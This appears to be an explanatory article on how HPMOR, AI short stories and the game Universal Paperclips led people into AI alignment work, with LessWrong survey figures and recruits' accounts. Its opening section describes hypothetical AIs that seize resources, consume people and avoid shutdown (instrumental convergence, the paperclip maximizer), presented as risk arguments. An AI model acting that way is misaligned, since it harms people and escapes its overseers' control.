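# How fiction and browser games brought people into AI alignment research

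## What are these stories and games, and what are they about?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Much of the interest in it comes from concern about AI risk, which here means the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Some people came to the field after studying machine learning, and some met the arguments at university. Others, more surprisingly, say they started with a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, a short story about an AI that got out of control, or a browser game about making paperclips. An on-ramp is whatever first leads a person toward working on alignment. It is not clear that the people who made these stories and games meant them to be on-ramps.

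Anyone who reads the AI stories or plays the game soon meets two ideas. One is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, gave the example of a machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. It might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers, since more computing power would improve its chances. It could do this without disliking anyone. The extra computers would help with almost any hard problem, and the machine can't solve any problem if it is switched off.

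The paperclip maximizer illustrates the same point with a sillier goal. It is an imagined AI that has the sole goal of making paperclips and uses up everything else, including people, to make them. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, presents it as the standard illustration of how an AI could destroy humanity even if its designers were competent and meant no harm. It is unclear who thought of it first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American AI theorist who later started that forum, mentioned an AI making endless paperclips in a mailing-list post in March 2003, and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom presented a paper with a fuller version that summer.

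Bostrom and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from the story. In Bostrom's version, the programmers mistakenly give the AI a bad goal, which researchers call an outer alignment failure. According to the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky has since said that the intended lesson was about inner alignment failure, in which people give the AI some other goal but its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to a human. Many people know only Bostrom's version.

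### Fan fiction, a clicker game and short stories

The best known of these works is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, or HPMOR, which Yudkowsky serialized online from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. It runs to about 660,000 words in 122 chapters. According to its LessWrong blurb, Harry's aunt Petunia married a scientist, and Harry arrives in the wizarding world "armed with Enlightenment ideals and the experimental spirit". The story is not about AI, though one irritated reader took the Sorting Hat's remarks on self-awareness as a lecture on machine consciousness.

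*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) set the pattern for rationalist fiction, in which characters solve problems by explicit reasoning that the reader can follow and copy. In a preface reproduced on Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture, Yudkowsky promised that the mysteries were "solvable, and meant to be solved" and that all the science was real. Other writers soon wrote rationalist versions of Twilight, Pokémon and Superman, and a few put AI at the centre of their stories. In Alexander Wales's *Branches on the Tree of Time* (2013), Kyle Reese of the Terminator films travels back in time to help Sarah Connor rewrite Skynet's faulty utility function, the formula that defines the machine's goals.

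In an incremental game, also called a clicker or idle game, the player automates simple actions and output grows ever faster. In Frank Lantz's *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player starts with a button marked "Make Paperclip" and, according to Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, goes on to convert the universe into a paperclip factory.

Other works are short stories about AI. In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a civilization with thousands of Einsteins, standing in for a superintelligent machine, spends decades thinking about very little data. In *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, a game company's chief executive builds an AI whose only drive is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies. The story is also My Little Pony fan fiction, so the categories overlap.

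| Work | Author | Year | Form | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2010–2015 | Serialized fan fiction | Mostly outside the story, in the author's notes and links |
| *Universal Paperclips* | Frank Lantz | 2017 | Incremental browser game | The player acts as the paperclip maximizer |
| *That Alien Message* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2008 | Short story | Human beings stand in for the AI |
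| *Friendship Is Optimal* | Iceman | 2012 | Fan fiction about AI | An AI pursues one odd goal to the letter |

### Where a reader could go next

A story that interests someone in AI risk does not by itself make them a researcher. HPMOR's readers could go on to LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had started in February 2009, a year before the first chapter, and filled with posts from an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias. Those essays, the Sequences, cover reasoning, cognitive bias and AI. Yudkowsky also already had an institute. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to July 2000. A sister nonprofit that teaches courses in reasoning, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), followed in 2011 and 2012.

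Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its membership overlaps considerably with LessWrong's, and it became an important source of money and people for alignment. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to EA, gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations about the technical research". That year it also gave CFAR about $1.3 million, including $304,000 for a summer programme on reasoning for high-school students. EA's careers adviser, 80,000 Hours, steers people toward work on AI risk. A reader could therefore go from a story to a forum, then to a workshop, and then to a job or a grant, meeting many of the same people along the way. The large AI companies now hire alignment researchers as well, so such a reader has more places to work.

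HPMOR, a free story on a fan-fiction site, also brought in donors before it was finished. According to Timelines Wiki, MIRI asked nearly every donor who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across the institute, and four named HPMOR. Four is a small number, and these were donors rather than researchers, but they were among the small institute's larger supporters.

### How much of this did anyone intend?

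"Unplanned" fits some of these works much better than others. *Universal Paperclips* seems to have had no recruiting aim, and any worry about AI that players come away with is a side effect. Lantz based the game on a thought experiment from the AI-risk literature, and Rhizome describes the player's upgrades as full of futurist in-jokes, which would be out of place in recruiting material.

HPMOR is harder to classify because Yudkowsky's own statements about it are mixed. He told Vice in 2015 that the plot had "spontaneously burped itself into existence" while he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction. In notes on finishing the book, he recalled it as "a wacky fanfiction I was doing in my downtime" and regretted that he had come to take it more seriously.

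But the preface that Fanlore reproduces also pointed readers to a page on how to learn everything the main character knows, and to "open job positions at a related nonprofit". In another note, Yudkowsky asked readers to recommend the story widely and to move on to the Sequences, calling the story "but a shadow" of them. He also tied the pace of new chapters to donations. When somebody wanted to give the Singularity Institute $10,000, he asked for the donor's name to work out how close the story was to the threshold for faster updates.

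Readers noticed early. In October 2010 jefftk (2010), in a blog post with the same title as the story, recognized "an author tract" that was probably meant to spread Yudkowsky's ideas about reasoning, and enjoyed the first ten chapters anyway. Less friendly fans were calling it bait for a cult by 2011. The economist James Miller, who had given money to the Singularity Institute, called it an "excellent marketing strategy" in a 2012 book, and thought it arrogant of Yudkowsky to assume that people who became more rational would also come round to his views. (Miller happened to share those views.)

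The strongest claim that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* was part of a plan came much later, from the blogger Scott Alexander (2025). He recalled that fifteen years earlier Yudkowsky had decided that Harry Potter fan fiction was the best way to "something something AI safety". Alexander doubted then that this was a good use of Yudkowsky's time, and now says he was thoroughly wrong. His recollection is decent evidence that people close to Yudkowsky saw the story as relevant to AI safety while he was writing it. It is weaker evidence that Yudkowsky had a detailed plan, because "something something" doesn't explain how the story would help.

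Most of this suggests that Yudkowsky wrote HPMOR to amuse himself and to teach reasoning, and hoped that some of the people who learned to reason his way would come to care about AI. He was open about this hope and put links where readers would find them. Over time, the use of the book became more direct. Fanlore's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* notes that people still use it to win others over to effective altruism. In *HPMOR*, a 2025 interview with Yudkowsky about the characters and the magic, Gretta asks fans at the beginning and end to pre-order his new book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

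Yudkowsky wrote *That Alien Message* as a lesson about AI. He explained its form in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He thought that if he described a superintelligence in a box looking at a webcam, readers would ask how it could know how to interpret a flat picture and think no further, without putting themselves in the machine's place or trying to solve its problem themselves. So he wrote about a civilization of human geniuses instead. His aim was to explain, and the essay contains no appeal for recruits.

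Commissioned fiction is the most deliberate kind. People write it for employers, or for sponsors of prizes or grants, who want to change how people or models think about AI. Sponsors state that purpose when they announce a contest.

### The library book

HPMOR's author himself came to AI through fiction, in his case that of Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 (Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, *Vinge, Vernor*). Vinge came upon the problem of superhuman minds through writing, since a writer cannot easily put down what a mind greater than their own would think. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story in which he tried to imagine what it would be like for someone to think better. Four decades later, he said that he had attempted "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself "precipitated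 over an abyss" (quoted in Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog, 2024).

Vinge (1993) made the case outside fiction in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He also asked whether people could guide events so that they would survive, which is close to the question alignment researchers ask now.

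Yudkowsky (1998) describes Vinge's effect on him in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, which he posted to a mailing list on 7 September that year. He recalls borrowing *True Names* from the library and reading, in the second paragraph of page 47, that human history would reach "a kind of singularity - a place where extrapolation breaks down". His first thought was that Vinge was right, and his next was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

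The dates in Yudkowsky's account are consistent. He says he published an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, a few months after the library visit, and Timelines Wiki dates its first version to 18 November 1996, when he was seventeen. His account of the visit was therefore written about two years after it, sooner than most conversion stories. A later essay, *My Childhood Death Spiral*, also on Read the Sequences, gives the same year and the same instant decision about the rest of his life. That version mentions neither Vinge nor the library, and it is less dramatic, describing only something that seemed "massively obvious in retrospect".

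Yudkowsky may have changed his plans because of an argument he found in a book of fiction, rather than because of a story. The post quotes the foreword of *True Names and Other Dangers*, Vinge's 1987 collection, so that is probably the book he borrowed. The sentence on page 47 sounds much more like an author's commentary than like a scene. He was also well prepared for the argument, since he had expected at eleven to work on nanotechnology and had heard at twelve of a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet.

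The book also did not turn Yudkowsky toward alignment, at least at first. In 1996 he resolved to create the intelligence explosion, the runaway process in which smarter minds build still smarter ones, and he was sure that the resulting superintelligences would be ethical. In the 1998 post he was still sure of that, but he no longer assumed that their ethics ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms", and he wanted to go ahead regardless. *My Childhood Death Spiral* treats the belief that superintelligence must bring "supermorality" as his real mistake. Vinge's fiction could have warned him, since the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) has a hostile superintelligence, the Blight, that threatens a galactic civilization. But the passage he read convinced him that the subject mattered more than anything else, and he remained wrong about the danger.

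Yudkowsky got to argue with Vinge's circle almost at once. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's singularity that same September on the Extropians mailing list, where Yudkowsky would mention paperclips five years later. Vinge posted on the 16th and the 19th, and Yudkowsky on the 18th. Yudkowsky has put some of that period into HPMOR. He told Gretta that its Harry is more or less himself at eighteen "with all the brakes taken off", and eighteen is the age at which he wrote the post about the library book.

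## How many alignment researchers came in this way?

LessWrong's members have surveyed one another on and off since 2009, regularly asking how they found the forum. Since 2012, between 20% and 30% of answers have named the fan fiction HPMOR. But the respondents are forum readers, most of whom never went into alignment research. Surveys of people closer to the field give a much less exact picture of fiction's influence, so the share of alignment researchers who came through HPMOR is far less certain.

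### What the forum's readers answered

According to *2012 Survey Results*, 1,195 people took LessWrong's survey that year, and 262 of them (22.1%) said HPMOR had referred them. The story was still unfinished, and its first chapter had come out less than three years earlier. Only two sources had brought in slightly more respondents: links on other blogs (23.5%) and Overcoming Bias, the blog that LessWrong grew out of (22.4%).

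Later surveys repeated the question:

| Survey | Responses | Named HPMOR | Share as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | 262 | 22.1% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 400 | 24.4% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 385 | 25.6% |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 542 | 26.4% |
| 2022 | 186 | 51 | 28.8% |
| 2023 | 558 | 149 | 28.5% |
| 2024 | 279 | 57 | 21.9% |

The percentages don't all measure the same thing, so they don't reliably show a steady rise and then a fall. Up to 2014, the organizers divided by roughly everybody who took the survey, and from 2016 they divided by the people who answered this question. About a third of the 2016 respondents skipped it, so HPMOR's 542 were 26.4% of the answers but under 18% of the respondents. The recent samples are also small. *2022 Survey Results* covers only 186 people. Even a random sample of readers that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and this sample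 wasn't random. LessWrong has since held another census, which closed in January 2026.

HPMOR also led among newer members, who had joined after Yudkowsky finished writing it. Screwtape, credited with the 2023 results in *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of its polls, checked this by removing everyone who had been in the community for more than five years. Of the 302 people left, 65 (21.5%) named HPMOR, more than named anything else. By subtraction, 84 of the other 221 (38%) had come that way. The story may have drawn people in more effectively while new chapters were appearing, or the people it drew in may have been more inclined to stay. A single survey isn't enough to tell which.

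In 2024, Screwtape applied a stricter filter, counting only people who had arrived within the past year. Of those 42 people, HPMOR had referred 8 and Scott Alexander's blogs 9. The sample is small (the 95% interval for HPMOR's share is about 10% to 33%), but HPMOR was still bringing in readers nearly ten years after Yudkowsky finished it.

Screwtape's description of HPMOR as practically always the largest source of referrals is right for the surveys of the 2020s but wrong for at least two earlier ones. In 2014, for instance, 464 people had followed a link from another site, while 385 had come through HPMOR. The comparison is a little unfair, because "a link" includes every blog and news site.

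Few survey respondents said other fiction brought them to LessWrong. The 2014 and 2016 surveys listed it as a separate answer, which 17 people chose in 2014 and 14 in 2016, about 1% each time. HPMOR was chosen 23 times as often as all other stories combined in 2014, and 39 times as often in 2016. So the claim that fiction brings people to LessWrong rests mostly on HPMOR. Screwtape offers two possible reasons: no other rationalist story is nearly as well known among fans of the original work, and HPMOR pointed readers to the forum, if only because Yudkowsky published it under the pen name Less Wrong.

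Readers liked some of the other stories. In 2014, six people named *That Alien Message* as their favourite LessWrong post, which put it among the ten most popular. They already used the site, so this isn't evidence that the story recruited them.

Women were more likely than men to arrive through HPMOR, at least in the early years. A forum member who went through the 2011 data found that 33% of the women and 17% of the men came that way. Women were also more likely to come through a friend (18% versus 10%), while men came more often from Overcoming Bias or another blog.

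*2012 Survey Results* reports that women made up 14% of the 262 people HPMOR had referred and about 10% of all respondents, a difference that the survey's organizer thought pretty minor. The difference looks larger when we compare the shares of women and men who came through HPMOR, as in the previous year. Fourteen percent of 262 is about 37 women, and 120 women took the survey, so HPMOR had brought in roughly 31% of the women and 21% of the men. That gap is about two standard errors, and many people took both surveys, so the second year is not a fully independent check on the first. Still, HPMOR does seem to have reached some people whom the blogs were missing, though most of the people it brought in were men.

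### From forum reader to researcher

Many people find a forum and go no further. In the 2012 LessWrong survey, about 46% of respondents were lurkers, who read the site without ever posting, and 8.4% had never heard of the Sequences until the survey mentioned them. Respondents weren't especially worried about AI either. When asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100, 160 people (13.5%) chose unfriendly AI, fewer than chose an engineered pandemic or environmental collapse.

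In the 2012 survey, 39 people, or 3.3%, gave AI as their field of work or study. In 2023, 82 people did, or 15.6%. The "AI" category in these surveys includes people who build products and don't work on alignment, and some alignment researchers presumably chose mathematics or philosophy instead.

One can get a very rough figure by assuming that HPMOR's recruits were exactly as likely as everybody else to work in AI. Then 22.1% of the 39, or eight or nine people, would have come through HPMOR in 2012, and about 23 of the 82 in 2023. The assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. People who came for a story may have cared less about AI than people who came for essays about it, or they may have been younger and freer to choose a career. Nobody needs a new survey to find out for 2012, because the organizer put the raw answers online for download. Anyone could count how many of those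 39 people had named HPMOR. (It would still be a count of people in AI, with alignment researchers somewhere among them.)

The survey also missed some people who were deeply involved. The 2012 organizer knew people who could plausibly be said to build their lives around the community but had never filled it in. One spent her time in the forum's chat channel and didn't see the announcement, and another mostly went to meetups. If the early alignment researchers were like these two, the survey missed some of them while including many casual readers.

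Effective altruists are another distinct group. About 28% of LessWrong's respondents called themselves effective altruists in both 2014 and 2023, and another 35% chose "sorta" in 2023. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare, or donate money while working in unrelated jobs. A survey of the movement is a closer proxy for alignment researchers in one way, because its members think about what work would do the most good, but most of them are not researchers either.

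Surveys of effective altruists have a sampling problem that affects estimates of HPMOR's influence. A commenter on *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* pointed out that LessWrong had put the questionnaire on its main page, while Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, had not emailed it to them. The organizers had apparently hoped to reach the entire movement, which would have made sampling irrelevant. Since they couldn't, the commenter expected LessWrong readers to be heavily over-represented.

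An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that LessWrong readers are 30% of the movement and that 25% of them came through HPMOR, compared with 2% of everybody else. The true share for the movement is then about 9%. If LessWrong readers make up 60% of the people who answer the survey, it will show about 16%, nearly twice the true share, even if everyone answers accurately.

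Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey sampled a group closer to alignment researchers. The funder invited people who were doing work on the long-term future that it considered important, or who seemed to have a good chance of doing so, and 217 responded. They described in their own words how they first encountered these ideas, and Open Philanthropy tagged each account by first exposure, with a separate tag for HPMOR.

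This is a better method than LessWrong's list of options because a respondent can explain that a friend recommended the story, which led to the forum and then to a job, and whoever tags the answer can see which came first. The separate tag also suggests that HPMOR came up often enough to distinguish it from other reading. Open Philanthropy published the share in a chart, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

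The survey also asked respondents what had increased their impact, and books and posts received 20 to 30% of the credit. That category includes a great deal of reading besides fan fiction, so HPMOR could account for only some of that share, possibly very little. Respondents also gave more negative ratings to items connected with the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong, than to other items. A count of first exposures doesn't capture this, because someone who came in through HPMOR and later decided that the surrounding community had harmed them counts the same as someone who is grateful for it.

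The 217 respondents were not a random sample of alignment researchers, and some worked on other problems affecting the long-term future, such as preventing pandemics or advising governments. Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite, so people it already knew about were much more likely to be counted. A machine-learning researcher who came to alignment through technical papers and had no contact with effective altruism would probably not have been invited. Such people are also unlikely to have started with HPMOR, so the survey may well overstate fiction's role in the field as a whole.

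AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran one survey for alignment researchers and another for the wider EA community, with about 375 respondents in total (Berg, 2024, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*). Having separate surveys suits this question because it keeps the answers of people who do alignment research separate from those of people who only support it.

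AE Studio's surveys still depended on who chose to respond, however. Each took about fifteen minutes and earned a $40 donation to a charity, which comes to $160 an hour. One reader suspected that this would attract people who were less involved and valued their time less, but at that rate even a busy researcher who cared about the charities would have had a decent reason to take part.

### How large could the share for games be?

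*Universal Paperclips* came out in 2017, so only the last three LessWrong surveys in the table could have included its players. No game appears among the published answers to those three. A player who found the forum after the game would have had to choose "other" or name the search or link they followed next. Screwtape also often grouped answers given by only a few people under "other", so that category may include a handful of players.

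Even a count of zero would put a limit on the share. Suppose that none of Open Philanthropy's 217 respondents had named a game as their first exposure. Let p be the true share of people who start with a game, in the population from which the respondents came. The chance that one randomly chosen person did not start that way is 1 − p, and the chance that 217 people in a row did not is (1 − p)²¹⁷. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

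(1 − p)²¹⁷ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0137

Any larger share would have produced at least one game player more than 95% of the time. A shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three gives almost the same answer. It divides 3 by the number of people, and 3/217 is about 1.4%.

A result of "none" would rule out games as a major route, but it would be compatible with a true share of 1.4% as well as zero. In a field of a thousand people, 1.4% would be 14 researchers.

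The "none" is an assumption, though. Open Philanthropy's respondents wrote free text, which somebody then sorted under tags. If no tag covers games, perhaps nobody mentioned a game, or perhaps one or two people did and their stories went under a broader tag. A single game player among the 217 would raise the upper bound to about 2.2%. Finding out would require the stories themselves or a full list of what went under each tag.

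The calculation also treats the respondents as a random sample, which they were not, and 2020 was early to look for an effect. Someone who played *Universal Paperclips* at sixteen when it came out was nineteen when Open Philanthropy sent its invitations, and few people are established researchers at that age. HPMOR had had longer, since its first chapter appeared ten years before the survey. Even a confirmed zero would be weak evidence about people who have entered the field since 2020.

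### Who is missing from the counts

All of these surveys reached people who had already joined a forum, a movement or a line of work. They can show what share of those people came through HPMOR, but not what share of HPMOR's readers went on to join, which someone would need to know before printing more copies. The two shares can be very different. If a million people had read the story and a thousand of them had joined LessWrong because of it, the story would have brought in one reader in a thousand, and it could still be the forum's largest source of members.

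*2022 Survey Results* warns against this mistake, "the confusion of the inverse". All three respondents who had picked "Christian (Other non-Protestant)" gave odds of at least 1% that shape-shifting lizard people control the world, and the organizer explained that this did not mean such Christians in general were more likely to believe it. The same caution applies to fan fiction. Screwtape went on a date with a woman who had read HPMOR and had no interest in LessWrong. She is probably much more typical of its readers than anyone in the surveys.

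People put off by the story or the forum are missing too. When the 2012 survey asked for descriptions of LessWrong in 140 characters or less, one person wrote "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter." That person still answered the survey, but others who felt the same way presumably left. If some of them might otherwise have gone into alignment research, HPMOR also kept people out of the field, and referral questions can't measure that loss.

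The "Named HPMOR" column in the table adds up to 1,846, but many of these are the same people answering in more than one year. In 2012, for example, 458 respondents had taken an earlier survey. The number of distinct people is certainly lower, and the published totals don't give it.

The answers also depend on memory, and many respondents were recalling something from years before. In 2023 the average respondent had been in the community for six years. Four people that year said both that they had joined within the past five years and that they had been there since the Overcoming Bias days, which ended in 2009. Screwtape, who also came through HPMOR, remembered finding LessWrong through a reminder in the author's notes, but later found such a reminder in only one or two of them. Screwtape may still have found the site that way, but had remembered the reminders as more frequent than they were.

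LessWrong's surveys probably overstate the influence of long stories, because respondents had to pick one source and would tend to pick the most memorable. A person who spent weeks on HPMOR is likely to remember it, and may forget the friend who sent the link or the blog post that came a month earlier. The question also didn't cover how respondents had found their source. One forum member made this complaint about the 2011 survey, in which almost half of the respondents said they had come from Overcoming Bias or HPMOR.

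The hardest problem is that some of HPMOR's recruits would have come anyway, a year or two later. In 2012, 849 respondents had read at least part of the story, but only 262 said it had referred them, so more than two thirds of its readers on the forum had arrived some other way. Many no doubt read it because they were already on LessWrong, where people kept recommending it. Even so, the story appeals largely to the same kind of people who find LessWrong through blogs, friends and search engines.

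If a fraction q of them would have come anyway, HPMOR added 262 × (1 − q) people to that survey, which is 131 if q is 50% and about 52 if q is 80%. None of these surveys measured q. The figures for women are a reason to estimate it lower, because they suggest the story reached people the blogs did not, and Screwtape also thinks it found a different audience. The large overlap in readership is a reason to estimate it higher.

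Counting alignment researchers also requires guessing what fraction of the people who would never have found LessWrong without a story would still have entered the field through a university course or a job in machine learning. That fraction has probably grown over time. In 2010 there were few ways to hear about AI risk, so a popular story that led to one of them could make a real difference. Someone who reads HPMOR today has very likely already heard the arguments elsewhere. But even a researcher who would have come anyway has done three more years of work if a story brought them in three years sooner.

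## How did Harry Potter fan fiction lead readers to alignment research?

HPMOR has almost nothing in it about AI, so readers who ended up in alignment research had to find the subject elsewhere, usually on LessWrong. The links were there from the first page, but they were easy to miss. The preface has a long list of things to find on the story's website, and the study page and job openings come near the bottom, below the fan art, the fan translations and a keyword for finding other readers on a dating site.

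### From the first chapter to a job

The opening chapters are typical of what the story teaches. Harry's adoptive father, an Oxford biochemist, thinks magic is nonsense, while his adoptive mother says her sister was a witch. Harry proposes to settle the matter by asking someone from Hogwarts to do some magic. Before Professor McGonagall begins, he makes both parents agree on what will count as evidence. His father may not dismiss the magic as a conjuring trick afterwards, and his mother may not excuse a failure by claiming that magic doesn't work when people are sceptical. McGonagall then lifts his father into the air. Anyone can immediately adopt this habit of fixing the test before seeing the result.

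Many readers stop in the early chapters. In the preface, Yudkowsky advises anyone who still dislikes the story after chapter 10 to give up. A commenter on Gretta's interview with him says that many people they recommended the book to found Harry off-putting because he lectures and seems to be right about everything. Harry makes serious mistakes, but they don't stand out that early in the story.

The people who kept reading had a reason to visit LessWrong before they cared about anything else on it. Yudkowsky had promised that they could solve the story's mysteries, and they tried to do so in the forum's discussion threads. The first several threads became unwieldy. The author's notes also took some effort to find. By the last chapter, according to the forum's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread* (2015), the notes from chapter 77 onward were on the story's own site,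 and a fan kept an archive of the earlier ones. Someone who came to the finished book could easily read all 122 chapters and miss most of the notes.

Readers moved easily from the forum to the Sequences. One fan of HPMOR recalled that the story had been "a teaser of what a rationalist could do", which the essays then made concrete. Another fan had read the essays first and then searched the story for examples of the techniques, so HPMOR can't have recruited that reader.

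After the Sequences, readers could meet people who already worked on AI risk at meetups, CFAR's workshops and effective altruism conferences. From there, the path looks much like the path into any other research field, with a degree, some papers, and a grant or a job. LessWrong's surveys don't follow the same people from one step to the next, so they can't show at which step the most people drop out. Far more people probably drop out at the early steps, because far more read a free Harry Potter story than apply to a workshop.

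### Alex Turner and Sonia Joseph

In 2014, Alex Turner scrolled past an article in which Elon Musk worried about extinction from AI, and rolled his eyes. In 2018 he looked for the best arguments on each side and decided that his first reaction had been completely wrong. A few years later he spoke to computer science students at Grinnell College, where he had graduated in 2016. By then he was finishing a dissertation on reducing extinction risk from AI and publishing at top AI conferences. He advised the students to read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), though he admitted that this would sound silly.

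Turner told the students that the story had let him see through the eyes of someone who cares deeply about the world and tries to do the most good he can. It had also made him feel he could think much better than he did. His college cognitive psychology classes hadn't even made him realize that he should try.

Turner gave a more concrete chain of events in the discussion that followed. He wanted to be more scholarly, like Harry, so he asked only for science books for Christmas in 2017. He then bought and read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on AI risk, and went on to work on the problem. He also credits HPMOR with introducing him to the Sequences, and through them to LessWrong, AI risk, effective altruism and CFAR's techniques. Neither route depends on anything the story says about AI. In the first, the arguments presumably came from Bostrom, and HPMOR made Turner the kind of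 person who would read them. He doesn't know what would have happened if he had found the story a year earlier or later.

His talk, which eight people attended, was also a small test of recommending HPMOR. They asked many questions about effective altruism and none about HPMOR, though Turner guessed that at least half of them had opened its website. The students had also read an assigned essay about caring, which may have influenced their questions more than the story did.

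Huet (2023) reports in the Bloomberg Businessweek article *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* that Sonia Joseph first read HPMOR at 14 and read it four times in her teens. She felt out of place at her high school in suburban Massachusetts, and she says the story "very much appeals to smart outsiders". She looked for Yudkowsky's other writing and found his arguments about hostile AI. Her interest in the rationalists then drew her toward effective altruism.

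Joseph became an AI researcher and later a public critic of the community the book had led her to. Huet's subtitle describes effective altruism as part of a web of "tech industry thinking, funding, living, zealotry—and alleged abuse". Turner, by contrast, lists CFAR's social circle among the good things he got from HPMOR. Leaving the community can be much harder than giving up on the book at chapter 10, because a disillusioned member may have friends, a home and a job in the same circle.

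### The mirror

Most of HPMOR is a school story involving a murderer. Harry befriends Hermione Granger and Draco Malfoy, and comes to admire Professor Quirrell, who teaches Defence and is secretly Voldemort. Quirrell persuades him to help break a prisoner out of Azkaban. Hermione dies, but comes back to life near the end. Most of the passages with alignment ideas are in the last fifteen chapters, and a reader who doesn't know the field could enjoy them all without noticing the ideas.

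In J. K. Rowling's first book, the inscription on a magic mirror, read backwards, says that it shows "not your face but your heart's desire". In chapter 109 of HPMOR, the last words are instead "your coherent extrapolated volition", the title of a paper by Yudkowsky (2004) about what a safe superintelligence should aim at. Very roughly, the paper proposes that the AI should work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those improved wishes agree, rather than do whatever people ask for today. "Extrapolated" refers to working out the improved wishes, and "coherent" to the agreement.

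In Rowling's book, Ron Weasley looks into the mirror and sees himself as head boy and Quidditch captain, which is what he wants at eleven. A mirror that properly extrapolated his wishes should show him what an older, better-informed Ron would choose, and perhaps something that is also good for other people.

Quirrell fools the mirror by making himself believe that he is Dumbledore. LessWrong readers noticed that he sees something rather like Ron's vision, a set of present wishes. They suggested that the mirror might not extrapolate very far, that Quirrell's imitation of Dumbledore might have lacked the full complexity of a person's wishes, or that Dumbledore might already have been so old and wise that further thought wouldn't change him much. One reader suspected that most of the difficulty in the real proposal lies in combining different people's values, which the mirror doesn't have to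 do with only one person in front of it.

These readers had come to talk about Harry Potter, but their discussion of alignment theory was reasonable. Another reader joked that "the entire HPMOR fanbase has just now googled the concept" and added that the story's purpose was to promote ideas anyway.

The 2025 interview gives little support for reading all of HPMOR as a coded lesson about AI. Yudkowsky told Gretta about a history of magic that he had worked out but never fully put into the story. Magic is so powerful that it keeps bringing civilization close to ruin. Each time, wizards cast a spell to weaken it, and later wizards find loopholes. One such spell is the Interdict of Merlin, which prevents anyone from learning powerful spells from books. Yudkowsky didn't connect this history with AI, though it sounds a lot like a parable about dangerous technology. He presented it as an attempt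 to rationalize a magic system that Rowling had made up for a children's book.

### What the Unbreakable Vow forbids

The clearest example of an alignment problem in the story is the Unbreakable Vow, a magically enforced promise that Voldemort makes Harry take in chapter 113. A prophecy says that Harry will tear apart the stars and that he is the end of the world. Voldemort intends to live forever, so he needs the world to survive. He means to kill Harry, but makes him take the vow first in case that goes wrong.

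In his Vow, Harry swears not to destroy the world by any act of his own and to "take no chances". If forced to choose, he may pick a smaller destruction over a bigger one. He may set the Vow aside only if it seems to be leading to the world's destruction itself and Hermione agrees. jes (2025), who had just reached this scene in the audiobook, paraphrases the Vow in *HPMoR problem* as a ban on any action that Harry "reasonably believes will cause the end of the world", and points out that it can never oblige him to act.

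Harry and Voldemort argue about the Vow in chapter 114 of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, while Harry plays for time. Their argument, and what Harry does next, supply some test cases:

| What Harry might do | Does the Vow allow it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Voldemort how the world might end | Not on his own judgment | Telling could cause the disaster or prevent it, so he must ask Hermione |
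| Try to think of ways to end it | No | Someone might steal the thoughts from his mind |
| Stay silent when his silence may endanger the world | Yes | The Vow restricts only what he does |
| Set off a small antimatter explosion | Yes | He is reasonably certain that it is too small to matter |
| Kill 36 of Voldemort's followers | Yes | They are not the world |

Harry hints that killing him might backfire in a way that leads to the end of the world, then refuses to explain. Voldemort is furious and objects that this refusal is itself a risk to the world. He is right, but he forgot to forbid it. He wrote a constraint, which rules out certain actions, and now wishes he had written a goal, which would have made Harry work to keep the world safe.

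A goal would have brought its own problems. Let p(a) be Harry's estimate of the chance that action a destroys the world. "Take no chances" could then mean at least three things:

- *Never do anything for which p(a) is above zero.* With a prophecy hanging over him, Harry can't be absolutely sure about any action. He would have to stand still until somebody shot him.
- *Never do anything for which p(a) is above some small number.* This leaves him free to act, but somebody has to choose the number, and Voldemort didn't.
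- *Always do whatever makes the chance of destruction as small as possible.* Harry would then have to do anything that helped, however terrible. One LessWrong reader wondered whether he would now try to freeze the whole world in time inside the mirror.

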